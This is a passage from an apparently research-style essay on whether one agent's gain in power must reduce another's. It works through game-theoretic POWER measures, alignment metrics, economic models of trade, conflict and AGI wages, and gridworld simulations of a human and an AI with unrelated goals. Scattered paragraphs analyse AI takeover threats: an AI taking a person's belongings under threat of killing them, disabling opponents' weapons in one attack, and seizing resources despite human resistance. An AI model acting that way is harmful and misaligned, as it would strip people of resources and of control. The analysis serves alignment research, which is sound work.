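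Shimi then reread the post and suggested that Turner's first guess had gone wrong by treating POWER as something like a player's prospects of winning, when it measures how well the player could do if everyone else kept their strategies fixed. Shimi admitted that he had missed this on his first reading. He became somewhat more enthusiastic but still thought that a single theorem of this kind needed a better explanation of why it mattered. His objection is fair for players in equilibrium, where the result adds little to the fact that the payoffs have a constant sum. Less obviously, opponents can all have a lot of POWER at once when they play badly.

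Turner hoped the work would support his broader intuition that if goals are unaligned, then "in worlds like ours", one person's gain in power must eventually reduce other people's power. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it assumes a constant-sum game.

### Forcing an outcome

Power can also be rivalrous in a sense that doesn't involve payoffs. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, studied voting in committees using effectivity functions. An effectivity function records, for every group of members and every set of outcomes, whether the group can force the final outcome into that set.

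A group of players can force the outcome into a set of outcomes if it has a strategy that puts the outcome there whatever the other players do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) lists a property called regularity, under which the remaining players cannot force the outcome outside a set if one group can force it inside. If both could, and both used their strategies, the outcome would have to be both inside and outside the set.

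The encyclopedia's main example is the Council of the European Economic Community under the Treaty of Rome. France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. An act proposed by the Commission needed 12 votes, so the three large countries could adopt it without the three small ones. Any other act needed 12 votes from at least four countries. This requirement let the small countries block an act by voting together, which took away the large countries' power to adopt one alone. That result follows from the voting rules, regardless of what each country wanted.

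In these votes, whenever a group could not adopt an act, the remaining voters together could block it. Gurvich and Naumova (2021), in *Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games*, call the rules of a two-player game "tight" if they have this property for every set of outcomes, meaning that player B can force the outcome outside the set exactly when player A cannot force it inside. So if tight rules are changed to let A force an outcome that it couldn't force before, B loses the ability to prevent that outcome.

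Gurvich and Naumova review a proof that a finite two-player game has tight rules if and only if it has an equilibrium without random choices for every possible assignment of payoffs. Games such as chess, in which players take turns and see every move, have tight rules. *Monotone bargaining is Nash-solvable* (2017) proves that a family of two-player bargaining games also has them, but that the natural extension to three players fails. With three players, a game with tight rules may lack such an equilibrium for some payoffs, and a game that has one for all payoffs may not have tight rules.

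Matching pennies is not tight, because if both players choose a definite side, A cannot force a match and B cannot force a mismatch. If A can see B's coin before choosing, A can force a match. B loses no guarantee, because it never had one, but its expected payoff at equilibrium falls from 0 to −1. A comparison of guarantees misses this loss. The order of moves matters here, and Newman, Gerding and colleagues (2026) work out which sets of outcomes a coalition can enforce when players act in sequence.

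Guarantees describe what B can attain in the worst case, so losing one may do B no harm. Suppose A gains the power to put every meeting on a Tuesday. B is no worse off if B prefers Tuesdays, or if A always lets B choose the day.

### Why a fixed stock of resources is not enough

Demski points out that the payoffs in game theory are utilities, which measure how much the players value an outcome. A game can therefore have a fixed stock of resources without having a fixed sum of utilities. Demski's objection is to the common practice of calling theft or an election zero-sum on the grounds that it moves something from one party to another without creating more of it.

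Suppose A and B both want 100 litres of water, and each extra litre is worth less to them than the last. If an agent's utility is the square root of the number of litres it has, an even split gives each a utility of about 7.1. If they fight, and each has an equal chance of winning everything, each has an expected utility of half of 10, which is 5. Both prefer the split, even though there are 100 litres either way. Two players in a constant-sum game can never both prefer one prospect to another, so rescaling their utilities cannot make this game constant-sum.

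When the stock of water is fixed, a larger share for A means a smaller share for B. But A can also do better by avoiding a fight, which would help B as well. So we can't infer from the fixed stock that every gain in A's attainable utility reduces B's.

Demski also shows that the sum of players' utilities depends on the units chosen. If we multiply all of A's payoffs in matching pennies by 100, A's preferences stay the same and the players are just as opposed, but their payoffs no longer have a constant sum and total POWER changes. Demski suggests calling a game "completely adversarial" if no possible outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. In a two-player game with random strategies, this means all possible payoffs lie on a downward-sloping line.

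One reader suggested specifying what is zero-sum. In politics, for instance, seats are zero-sum, but different governments can leave everyone better or worse off.

### Shared goals and mixed motives

When all the players have identical payoffs, anything that raises one player's payoff raises everyone's. Even then, a player's POWER can be lower than in its best case, although Stavrianos suspected otherwise. Suppose that two players can each work on a small project or a large one. They get 1 each if they both choose the small project, 3 each if they both choose the large one, and nothing if they choose differently. If both are working on the small project, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1. Each player's best case is 3, but they need to coordinate to reach it, even though their interests don't conflict.

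In most games, the agents' payoffs are somewhere between identical and opposite. Suppose A and B currently get 2 each, written (2, 2), and B has no choices to make. A then gains a new option.

| Payoffs from the new option (A, B) | What A does | Change in A's POWER | Change in B's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | Uses it | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| (3, 0) | Uses it | 2 to 3 | 2 to 0 |
| (0, 10) | Ignores it | None | None |

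A gains the same amount from (3, 3) as from (3, 0), so A's payoffs alone don't show how B is affected. A's POWER rises as soon as A has the option, but B's POWER changes only when A uses it, because the definition takes A's strategy as given.

A new option may even leave A worse off when B can respond. Suppose the two keep supplies in a common store, and B can either share its supplies or guard them. At first A can only share. B then chooses to share too, and each gets 2. Later, A becomes able to grab B's supplies.

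| | B shares | B guards |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | (2, 2) | (0, 1) |
| A grabs | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Grabbing is better for A whatever B does. B can see this and guards its supplies, so both end up with 1. A's extra option reduces both players' POWER from 2 to 1, and A would be better off if it could visibly give up the option.

For this sort of reason, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, choose not to measure an agent's capability by its number of strategies. Sandroni and Kets (2022), in *The Value of a Coordination Game*, show that in games where players try to coordinate, a policy that raises everyone's payoffs can reduce welfare.

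### Measuring how far goals agree

Stavrianos hoped to show that POWER is scarcer when players' goals are less similar, with constant-sum games at one extreme and identical payoffs at the other. He continued this work in *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), which starts from two inequalities:

the total payoff the players get ≤ the highest total they could get ≤ the sum of each player's separate best payoff

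A gap between the first two quantities means that the players are coordinating badly. A gap between the last two means that they cannot all have their favourite outcome at once. Stavrianos measures alignment by this second gap, with a minus sign:

α = the highest total payoff − the sum of each player's separate best payoff

α is 0 when a single outcome is best for everyone, and negative otherwise. In matching pennies, the total is always 0 and each player's best payoff is 1, so α is −2. Stavrianos also calculates α for the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation gives a total of 4, and the best payoff for each player is 3, so α is again −2. He puts the match down to the arbitrary sizes of the payoffs. Still, the same score describes a game in which one player's gain is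 always the other's loss and a game in which both can gain.

α matches the effect on B for two of the three new options above. It is 0 before A has any of them, stays at 0 with the option worth (3, 3), and falls to −1 with the one worth (3, 0). But it falls to −2 with the option worth (0, 10), even though A ignores that option and B loses nothing. Stavrianos acknowledges the underlying problem, which is that α depends on every possible outcome, however implausible, because it is calculated without regard to what the players will do. He does not claim to have found the right measure, and he lists the connection between alignment and the scarcity of POWER among his unanswered questions.

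Earlier in 2021, Stavrianos tried another approach in *Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, which he describes as unreviewed. Roughly, a player's IMPACT is how much its action shifts the expected value of some outcome. He proves that the variances of the players' separate IMPACTs cannot add up to more than the variance of the outcome. This limits the players' influence whether their interests agree or conflict. If several players toss fair coins and the outcome is the number of heads, each coin accounts for an equal share of the variance. If the outcome is instead whether the number of heads is odd, no single coin shifts the expected value, though the coins together determine the result. Stavrianos only conjectures a link between IMPACT and POWER.

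Turner put the question to other researchers in *Open problem: how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal-form games?* (2021). One suggestion was the correlation between the players' payoffs, which is −1 in a zero-sum game and +1 when their payoffs always rise and fall together. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a measure based on what a player actually does:

B's alignment with A = (A's payoff − the worst B could have given A) / (the best B could have given A − the worst B could have given A)

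Turner provisionally accepted this answer, which allows for perfect alignment even in a zero-sum game. If A shows heads in matching pennies and B deliberately shows heads too, B's alignment with A is 1. At the equilibrium, B's alignment is undefined because nothing B does can change A's expected payoff, so the formula divides 0 by 0.

The same idea applies roughly to the farmers and the excavator. Before A had the machine, B harvested 6 tonnes in a range from 2 to 10, so A's alignment with B was 4/8. Afterwards B harvested 7 tonnes in a range from 0 to 14, so the score was 7/14. A's alignment stayed at one half, while B's harvest rose and its worst case fell from 2 tonnes to 0. Even a good measure of how one agent treats another therefore needs to be combined with how much the agent can do.

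Another contributor to the discussion gave an example in which the balance of power changes behaviour while goals stay the same. An AI system can gain 2 by taking a person's belongings, and the person would lose 10. If the person tries to take something from the AI, it will kill them. So the AI takes the belongings and the person does nothing. If the person becomes as powerful as the AI, each can steal from the other, and they face a prisoner's dilemma in which some kinds of reasoning would lead both to cooperate. The contributor argued that the AI should not then count as better aligned, because only the person's strength has changed. The change does, however, make a large difference to the utility the person can attain.

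Sourbut and colleagues later developed a more systematic set of measures for games in which people delegate decisions to machines. They first rescale the players' utilities so that units don't affect the comparison, which removes one weakness of α. They also separate alignment from capability, and an agent can have any combination of the two. They define capability as how close an agent comes to its best reply, on a scale where its worst reply scores 0 and its best scores 1.

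In one of the paper's examples, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway, worth 6, or a coastal road, worth 2, with a penalty if both choose the same route. The highest average payoff is 4, when the cars take different routes. If each could have its best outcome at once, the average would be 6. The difference of 2 corresponds to the gap that α measures, expressed per player.

Sourbut and colleagues show how alignment and capability together determine the average welfare of users who delegate to machines. An average can rise while one user loses, so this result does not establish how a gain in one player's capability affects what another can attain. They also prove that even if every machine shares its user's preferences perfectly and always makes its best reply, the users' average welfare at the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily far below the best average they could have had.

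## Economic models of taking, trading and fighting over resources

Economists often start with goods, skills and the means of fighting, and work out from these what each agent can get, whereas game theorists usually specify the payoffs at the start. Economic models therefore help identify which features of a situation make A's gain harmful to B.

### Ten units of water

Suppose there are 10 units of water. B needs 4 units to achieve its goal in full, and with less water it achieves the goal in proportion. A holds x units, and B can use all the rest. A fraction s of the water A holds also benefits B, for instance because some of it drains from A's fields onto B's. On a scale from 0 to 1, B's attainable utility is

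min(1, (10 − x + sx)/4)

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. B starts to lose when the water it benefits from falls below 4 units, which happens when x rises above 6/(1 − s).

| Units A holds | B's attainable utility if s = 0 | If s = 0.2 | If s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

If A's water does nothing for B, A begins to harm B at 6 units. If a fifth of A's water benefits B, harm begins at 7.5 units. If half of it does, the threshold is 12 units, which is more than the total supply, so A can take all the water without harming B.

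Whether A's gain leaves B worse off depends on scarcity, satiation and spillover. Scarcity means there is too little to satisfy everyone. With 14 units in the stock, A could hold 10 and still leave B enough. Satiation means an agent eventually stops wanting more, and spillover is the benefit B gets from what A holds. If B always wanted more water, even A's first unit would leave B worse off, unless all of that unit's benefit reached B. If A never wants more than 5 units, it will never reach the threshold at which its gains start to harm B.

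The example also shows that A can grow for a long time without affecting B and then suddenly begin to harm it. With no spillover, B loses nothing when A grows from 2 units to 5, but it loses a quarter of its goal when A grows from 7 to 8.

### Trade when property is secure

The example leaves out trade. If property is secure, B can refuse any exchange that would make it worse off by its own standards. Voluntary exchange therefore cannot leave B worse off than under autarky, where it uses only what it owns, however market prices change. But B may be getting far more from trade than it could get alone, and A's growth can take that extra benefit away.

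The economist Paul Samuelson argued in *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004) that if China improves at making goods in which America used to have the advantage, and nothing else changes, American income per head can fall permanently. His argument starts from the premise that countries trade because their productivity differs, according to Conversable Economist's *Evidence on the Samuelson Conjecture* (2014).

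Suppose agent B can spend its time making 12 tools, 4 units of food, or a mixture, while agent A can make 4 tools, 12 units of food, or a mixture. Each agent's utility is the square root of the product of its tools and its food, so each wants some of both. On its own, B does best with 6 tools and 2 units of food, for a utility of about 3.5. If B makes only tools, A makes only food, and they exchange half of what they make, each has 6 tools and 6 units of food, for a utility of 6.

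| What A can make with all its time | What B ends up with | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 food or 4 tools | 6 tools, 6 food | 6 | 6 |
| 24 food or 4 tools | 6 tools, 12 food | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 12 food or 36 tools | 6 tools, 2 food | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| 12 food or 108 tools | 18 tools, 2 food | 18 | 6 |

When A gets better at growing food, which B buys, food becomes cheaper and B gains as much as A does. When A becomes able to make 36 tools, it must give up 3 tools for each unit of food it grows, as B must. Neither can then benefit from trading with the other, so B loses its gains from trade and can attain only what it could produce alone.

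B recovers its loss if A keeps getting better at making tools. Once A can make 108 tools, it gives up 9 tools for each unit of food it produces, so B switches to selling food and does as well as it did at first. In this example, B does worst when both give up the same number of tools to produce a unit of food. A trading partner that is better at producing everything can still be a good one if it is much better at some things than at others.

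Samuelson also held that progress of this kind raises average world income. The gainers could therefore compensate the losers, but trade alone doesn't make them do so. The country that improves can also lose. If China gets better at making its own exports but foreigners buy little more of them as the price falls, China's income can fall.

Whether A's gain hurts B depends on whether A improves at providing what B sells or what B buys. An AI system trained to do paid work will improve at what many people sell, but people also buy such work from one another. A translator may lose income when a system learns to translate and gain when the same system makes legal advice cheaper.

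The guarantee of self-sufficiency may not help that translator much. A farmer with land and seed could live without trade, but most people own little besides their ability to work and could not maintain their standard of living alone. The guarantee also doesn't cover damage to what B owns. If A's wells dry out B's, B's position without trade gets worse, even though no one has broken into B's property or forced B to sell anything.

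### Wages when machines can do all work

Much of what people own is their labour. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what labour would be worth after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge needed to turn computing power into every kind of economically valuable work. He assumes that computers can eventually do each kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, which put people and computers to their most productive uses and pay each the value of what it adds.

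Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if growth can continue only if the economy gets ever more of that work or its value rises without limit. Energy production is one possible example he gives. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, because the economy can keep growing without more of it. He proves that machines eventually do every type of bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, while some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

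Restrepo argues that essential tasks would eventually be automated, even though the theory of trade might suggest that people would keep some of them. The amount of work people could do in those tasks would stay fixed while everything else grew, so the tasks would hold back the whole economy until someone automated them.

Once computers can do a job, an hour of human work is worth the computing power it saves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, the economy's output is

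v × (Q + H)

where Q is the supply of computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and v is what one unit of computing power adds to output. Total wages are v × H. Suppose v is 4 and H is 100. When Q is 100, output is 800 and workers receive 400, or half. When Q reaches 9,900, output is 40,000 and workers still receive 400, now only 1 per cent. People in supplementary work earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise firms would replace them.

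Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computing capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. On those figures, ten billion people would account for about one part in 10²⁶ of that capacity, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

Workers' share can fall without reducing what they can buy. Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before, using the idea of a "no-AGI zone". If a small but representative group of workers left the new economy and produced in the old way, it could still make as much as it used to earn. If that were more than the group earns in the new economy, moving it would raise total output. But competitive markets already maximize output, so the group must earn at least as much in the new economy as it did before.

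The result covers workers as a whole, and some can still lose. A profession may earn a premium because only its members can do some essential task. If computing power is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate the task, the premium vanishes as soon as someone finds a method, and wages in that profession drop. If the method exists but computing power is scarce, wages adjust gradually.

The proof for the no-AGI zone also depends on human skill and computing power being the only scarce resources. Restrepo notes that if production needs another scarce resource, such as land or energy, the zone would have to compete for it with the AGI economy and the proof would fail. Suppose a household earns 20 a day and needs 4 units of energy a day, which cost 2 each. If data centres bid the price up to 6, the household's energy would cost 24 a day, more than it earns, even though its wage hasn't changed.

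Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, partly because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that people's combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would rise in any case, because people own these resources. This applies to the household only if it owns some of them. If it owned 4 units of energy, it could use them itself whatever the market price.

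AI systems need electricity, land and materials, so the guarantee on wages does not hold for them. Whether people lose depends on how quickly the supply of these scarce resources expands and on who owns them. Ownership matters for computing power too, since nearly all income eventually goes to its owners. Restrepo mentions two remedies, a universal income and treating computing power as a public resource.

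In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin connect Restrepo's model with a familiar comparison between people and ants. They argue that even a far more capable system might benefit from trading with people, because its own time and resources have other uses. That is a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them. Restrepo's markets rule out taking, so the argument doesn't show that the system would trade rather than take what people have. Whether a powerful AI would leave humans even a small share when it could take everything is a separate dispute.

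### Taking when there is no property

*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without property rights. Agents have a fixed ranking by strength that everyone knows, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without using up any resources. An allocation of goods is a jungle equilibrium if no agent can improve its position by taking goods from a weaker agent or goods that nobody holds.

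In one equilibrium, the strongest agent chooses the best bundle of goods it can consume, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking, so the weakest gets whatever the others leave. With suitably smooth preferences and limits on consumption, this is the only equilibrium. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) show in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* that slightly looser assumptions allow other equilibria, which they attribute to the rule that a stronger agent takes from only one weaker agent at a time.

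The allocation is efficient, which means that nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. An efficient allocation can still leave the weak with nothing. If A has all the water and benefits from every unit, the allocation is efficient even though B has none, because giving B any water would make A worse off.

How much a weaker agent gets depends on how much the stronger one can consume. In the earlier example of 10 units of water with no spillover, suppose A is the stronger agent. If A can consume 5 units, B still gets the 4 it needs. If A can consume 8, B gets 2 and achieves half its goal. If A can consume an unlimited amount, B gets nothing.

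Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that without limits on consumption, the strongest agent would take everything. They defend the limits by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. They attribute any desire for unlimited wealth to a wish for influence, display or status, which their model leaves out.

Whether an agent's strength harms others also depends on tastes. In one of their examples, there are as many houses as agents and nobody can use more than one, so even the weakest agent gets a house, though it chooses last. If the strongest agent most prefers the house that everyone else likes least, its strength doesn't leave the others worse off. At some market prices that would support the same allocation, the strongest agent would even be the poorest.

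In the jungle model, an agent A gains power by rising in the strength ranking. Agents still stronger than A after its rise lose nothing. An agent that A overtakes now chooses after A, and loses only if A wants something that agent would have chosen.

An AI system has no bodily needs to satisfy, so only its goal can limit how many resources it has a use for. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's toy world, the agent's goal is to have as many 1s as possible, so it can use more energy as long as there are cells left to change. A system that only has to keep one building warm needs far less, although it might still gather spare resources as insurance against failure. Strong people who eventually have enough are therefore a poor guide to how AI systems with open-ended goals would behave.

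Even when the strong can consume only a limited amount, the weak may go without if the strong are careless about which resources they use. In a separate comment at the end of the article, Piccione points out that there may be several ways to produce all that the strongest agent can consume. Suppose A can heat its house equally well with wood or coal, but B's stove burns only wood. If A burns the wood and leaves the coal, B goes cold even though A gains nothing by choosing wood. A would have burned the coal if it had given even slight weight to B's interests.

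Rubinstein comments that taking need not use up resources if everyone knows who is stronger, because the strong can persuade the weak to hand things over without a fight. When the outcome of a fight is less certain, each side may devote resources to fighting that it could have used to produce something.

### When fighting uses up resources

*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) argues that in struggles over resources, poorer sides often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they benefit from putting relatively more into fighting.

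In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and fighting determines how they divide it. Heley (2022), in *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the equations. If A puts a units into fighting and B puts in b, then

A's share of the pool = aᵐ / (aᵐ + bᵐ)

and B gets the rest. The number m measures how decisive fighting is. If A fights with twice as much as B, its share is 2/3 when m is 1 and 16/17 when m is 4.

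In the full model, the two sides' output can be worth more in combination, but in the simplest version it adds up. Suppose that A has 60 units of resources, B has 40, and m is 1. At the Nash equilibrium, each side puts 25 into fighting, so A produces 35 and B produces 15. Each gets 25 from the pool of 50, so B ends with half the income after starting with 40 per cent of the resources.

B catches up because the side with the smaller share has more reason to fight. When either side moves one unit from production to fighting, the pool shrinks by one unit, and each side bears that loss in proportion to its share. A side with less than half the pool therefore bears less than half the loss. In this example, it keeps adding to its fighting effort until the shares are equal.

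The conflict leaves both A and B with less than they would have had if they had lived in peace and kept their own output, which was 60 for A and 40 for B. A loses more than B, so B has gained relative to A.

Whether B loses when A gains power depends on the kind of power A gains. If A's resources grow from 60 to 100, B's income rises from 25 to 35, because each side puts 35 into fighting and gets half of the larger pool. If A instead keeps 60 units but each unit it spends on fighting counts as four (an assumption added to Hirshleifer's model), B's income falls from 25 to about 17 and A's rises to about 33.

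B is less able to resist when A is much richer and fighting is more decisive. The following table shows the equilibrium when A has 90 units and B has 10. B puts all 10 into fighting.

| Decisiveness of fighting (m) | A's fighting effort | Total income | B's income | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 21.6 | 32% |
| 2 | 22.4 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 17% |
| 4 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 4.8 | 7% |

B has 10 per cent of the resources. It receives more than 10 per cent of the income when m is 1 or 2, but less when m is 4. This fits Hirshleifer's general condition that the richer side gains relatively only when conflict is decisive enough, meaning that m is high enough. When m is 4, B's income is less than half of the 10 units it could have produced in peace.

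Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Most participants behaved much as the equilibrium predicts, rather than cooperating to increase total income. They cooperated somewhat more than predicted, especially when they kept the same partner from round to round. The results also gave some support to the paradox. However, participants could learn what to expect from one another, which may not be possible in a conflict that one side can end with a single action.

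The paradox may also depend on who is fighting whom. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models groups that fight each other while their members fight among themselves. In the model, the poorer side gains ground in conflicts within a group but not in those between groups. If people faced an AI system as a group, weaker people's frequent gains against richer neighbours would therefore be a weak reason for optimism.

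How far Hirshleifer's result would carry over to AI depends on whether the poorer side can reach what the richer side produces and whether a small advantage in fighting decides the whole outcome. If an AI system could disable its opponents' computers and weapons in one attack, conflict with it would be highly decisive. If it produced its output in places people could not reach, they could not capture any of it however hard they fought. An AI system that still relied on human-run power stations and factories would be more exposed.

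### When growth ends in conflict

In Hirshleifer's model, the two sides meet only once. Delgado-Vega and Lee (2024), in *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict*, describe conditions under which agents who deal with one another for years still fail to cooperate, even though each can punish the other for taking too much.

Two agents own shares of a pie. In every period, each either adds a fixed amount to the pie or tries to move a fixed fraction of it from the other's share to its own. If both try to take, their efforts cancel out. An agent's income in each period is its share multiplied by the size of the pie. Firms face this kind of choice when they decide between advertising their industry's product and advertising their own brand.

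Suppose each contribution adds 1 unit to the pie, and a successful attempt to take moves 1/16 of the pie. A and B have equal shares of a pie of 6.5 units. If B contributes, A gains 1/2 by contributing too, since it gets half of the unit it adds. If A tried to take instead, it would gain 1/16 of 7.5 units, or 0.47. A therefore contributes, B does the same for the same reason, and the pie grows to 8.5 units. If B contributed again, A would now gain more by taking, since 1/16 of 9.5 units is 0.59. The same is true for B, so both try to take, neither succeeds, and the pie stops growing permanently.

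In general, an agent contributes only while

size of the pie < (g/k) × h − g

where g is the amount each contribution adds, k is the fraction an agent can take, and h is the agent's share. In the example, the limit is 16 × 1/2 − 1, or 7 units. Contributions add the same amount at every size of the pie, but the gain from taking grows with the pie, so it eventually becomes larger.

Threats of future punishment don't help sustain cooperation, however patient the agents are. An agent that takes some of the pie can defend its new share forever. By ending cooperation, it risks only future growth, which is no larger for a big pie than for a small one. Once the pie is big enough, the gain from taking must therefore exceed any gain from cooperating. Just before the pie reaches that size, the agents know that cooperation is about to end, so they have no future cooperation to lose by taking. The same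 reasoning applies at every earlier step, so only the immediate gains matter.

Unequal shares slow this process. Suppose the pie starts at 0.5 units and A holds three quarters of it. Both contribute until the pie reaches 4.5 units. B then begins to take, while A keeps contributing because it still gets most of each unit it adds. By the time the pie reaches 8.5 units, the shares are equal and A stops contributing too. B had more reason to take because its share was smaller, much as in Hirshleifer's paradox.

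If the shares are more unequal when the pie is already fairly large, A may keep part of its lead and the pie may grow larger. But Delgado-Vega and Lee show that B, which has the smaller share, prefers more equal shares of a smaller pie.

The ability to take can make both agents poorer. If each could take 1/8 of the pie instead of 1/16, equal partners starting with a pie of 0.5 units would stop growing it at 4.5 units instead of 8.5, and each would get 2.25 units per period instead of 4.25. Delgado-Vega and Lee conclude that institutions that limit taking, such as checks and balances, can allow more growth if they don't also make contributing too hard. The conflict over shares is zero-sum, but the game as a whole is not constant-sum, because both agents would do better if both went back to contributing.

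The conclusion depends on each contribution adding a fixed amount to the pie. If each added a fixed percentage instead, the gains from contributing and from taking would rise together as the pie grew, and its size would no longer determine which was better. With equal shares and 1/16 at stake, contributing would be better at every size if each contribution added more than about 14 per cent. AI systems that help to build more computing power, which then runs more AI systems, could produce this kind of compounding growth, in which case the model gives less reason to expect cooperation to break down.

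B is secure in the model because it can always stop A from taking more by trying to take something itself. An AI system in A's position might grow strong enough to take resources even while people resisted, and people's share could then shrink to nothing, however large the total had become.

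## Simulations in which two agents have unrelated goals

In the economic models, A and B come into conflict because both have a use for the same goods. Edouard Harris asked whether two agents would still interfere with each other if their goals were unrelated. In 2022, he extended his calculations of POWER on small grids to two agents, H and A, which represent a human and a powerful AI system.

Harris concluded that agents with unrelated goals still tend to compete, and described this as direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. The experiments are calculations in which a computer finds the best policy for each of many random goals and averages the results. Their findings about conflict therefore depend heavily on the rules of the model.

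### Training H first and A second

The two agents move at the same time, and each can stay put or go to a neighbouring cell. A state is a pair of positions, so a grid of nine cells has 9 × 9 = 81 states. An agent's goal gives each of these states a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. As Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, explain (the second name is a forum username), the calculation has three stages:

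1. A moves at random, choosing each available action with equal probability, while H learns the best policy for its own goal.
2. H's policy stays frozen while A learns the best policy for A's goal, given what H does.
3. H keeps its old policy and A follows its new one. The program computes the rewards each can expect from every starting state and averages them over many pairs of goals.

The first stage represents people living in a world without the AI system. Freezing H's policy represents the assumption that the system learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed.

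The two formulas are:

POWER of H in state s = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over pairs of goals of [V_H(s) − R_H(s)]

POWER of A in state s = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over pairs of goals of [V_A(s) − R_A(s)]

V_H(s) and V_A(s) are the discounted rewards that H and A can expect from s when H follows its frozen policy and A follows the policy it learned in response. R_H(s) and R_A(s) are their present rewards. (The main text of the posts subtracts A's present reward in H's formula. This looks like a slip, since the technical appendix subtracts H's.)

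The formulas look alike, but only A makes a best reply. V_A is the most A could get given H's behaviour, so A's POWER is an average of attainable utility, like the original measure by Turner and colleagues. V_H is what H gets from a policy it learned before A had a goal. H might do better by changing that policy, so H's POWER in this model can be lower than its average attainable utility but never higher.

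Harris chose this asymmetry so that POWER would have a single value. If both agents had to respond optimally to each other, he would have needed a Nash equilibrium, and a game can have several equilibria with different payoffs.

### Results on nine cells

Harris first gave the two agents identical goals, so they receive the same reward at every step. Their POWER is therefore the same in every state, with a correlation of 1. Each agent has more POWER when either of them is in the centre of the grid. H benefits slightly more from A's freedom of movement than from its own. Its POWER is 0.921 when A is in the centre and H is in a corner, and 0.914 when they swap places. Only A has learned how the other agent behaves, so it can make better use of a central position for both.

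When the goals were unrelated, H had the most POWER when it was in the centre and A was in a corner, and less when both were in the centre. A's POWER also depended on its own position, but H's position hardly affected it. Harris attributes this to A's ability to exploit H's predictable policy almost perfectly. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. Harris calls this "instrumental misalignment-by-default", meaning that unrelated goals are enough to make the agents' POWER negatively correlated.

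Harris then asked how similar the goals would have to be to remove the negative correlation. For each pair of goals, the program gave the agents identical goals with probability β and unrelated goals otherwise, so the correlation between their rewards was β. As β rose from 0 to 1, the correlation between their POWER rose from about −0.5 to 1, crossing zero at a β of about 0.2. He took this to mean that people would have to make a real effort to align an AI system's goals with their own just to reach a neutral position.

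When β is 0.2, one pair of agents in five has identical goals and the other four have unrelated goals, so no pair has goals that only partly match. Harris notes that the POWER of each state is therefore a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases.

An invented example shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose that moving A from a corner to the centre raises both agents' POWER by 0.04 if their goals are identical. If their goals are unrelated, the move raises A's POWER by 0.04 and lowers H's by 0.01. On average, H's POWER changes by

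0.04β − 0.01(1 − β) = 0.05β − 0.01

which is zero when β is 0.2. If H had lost 0.04 in the unrelated case, the threshold would have been 0.5. The threshold depends on how much H gains from a perfectly aligned A and loses to an unrelated one, and it tells us nothing about an AI system whose goal is a flawed copy of a human's.

Harris also warns against using correlation to measure alignment outside examples like his. Two goals could agree about most states, and so be highly correlated, even though A's best states were among H's worst. A would then head for a state that was terrible for H.

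### The maze and the blocked corridor

The larger experiments all used unrelated goals and took place in a maze of 31 cells, which has 31 × 31 = 961 states. Harris and simonsdsuo compared short-sighted agents (discount factor 0.1) with far-sighted ones (0.99). They also tried forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 states. Without this rule, the agents can pass through each other.

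| Correlation between H's and A's POWER | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but the rule weakens the conflict between short-sighted agents and strengthens it between far-sighted ones. The formula for POWER helps to explain why, because it gives the reward at the next step a weight of 1 − γ, which is 90 per cent for the short-sighted agents and 1 per cent for the far-sighted ones.

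When two short-sighted agents stand side by side, the rule takes away one of each agent's immediate moves. This lowers both agents' POWER in these states and brings the correlation closer to zero. In one pair of states, H stays in the same cell while A is either next to it in a corridor or further away at a junction. Without the rule, H's POWER is 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction, where A has more options. With the rule, the figures are 0.640 and 0.651, so H has slightly more POWER with A at the junction.

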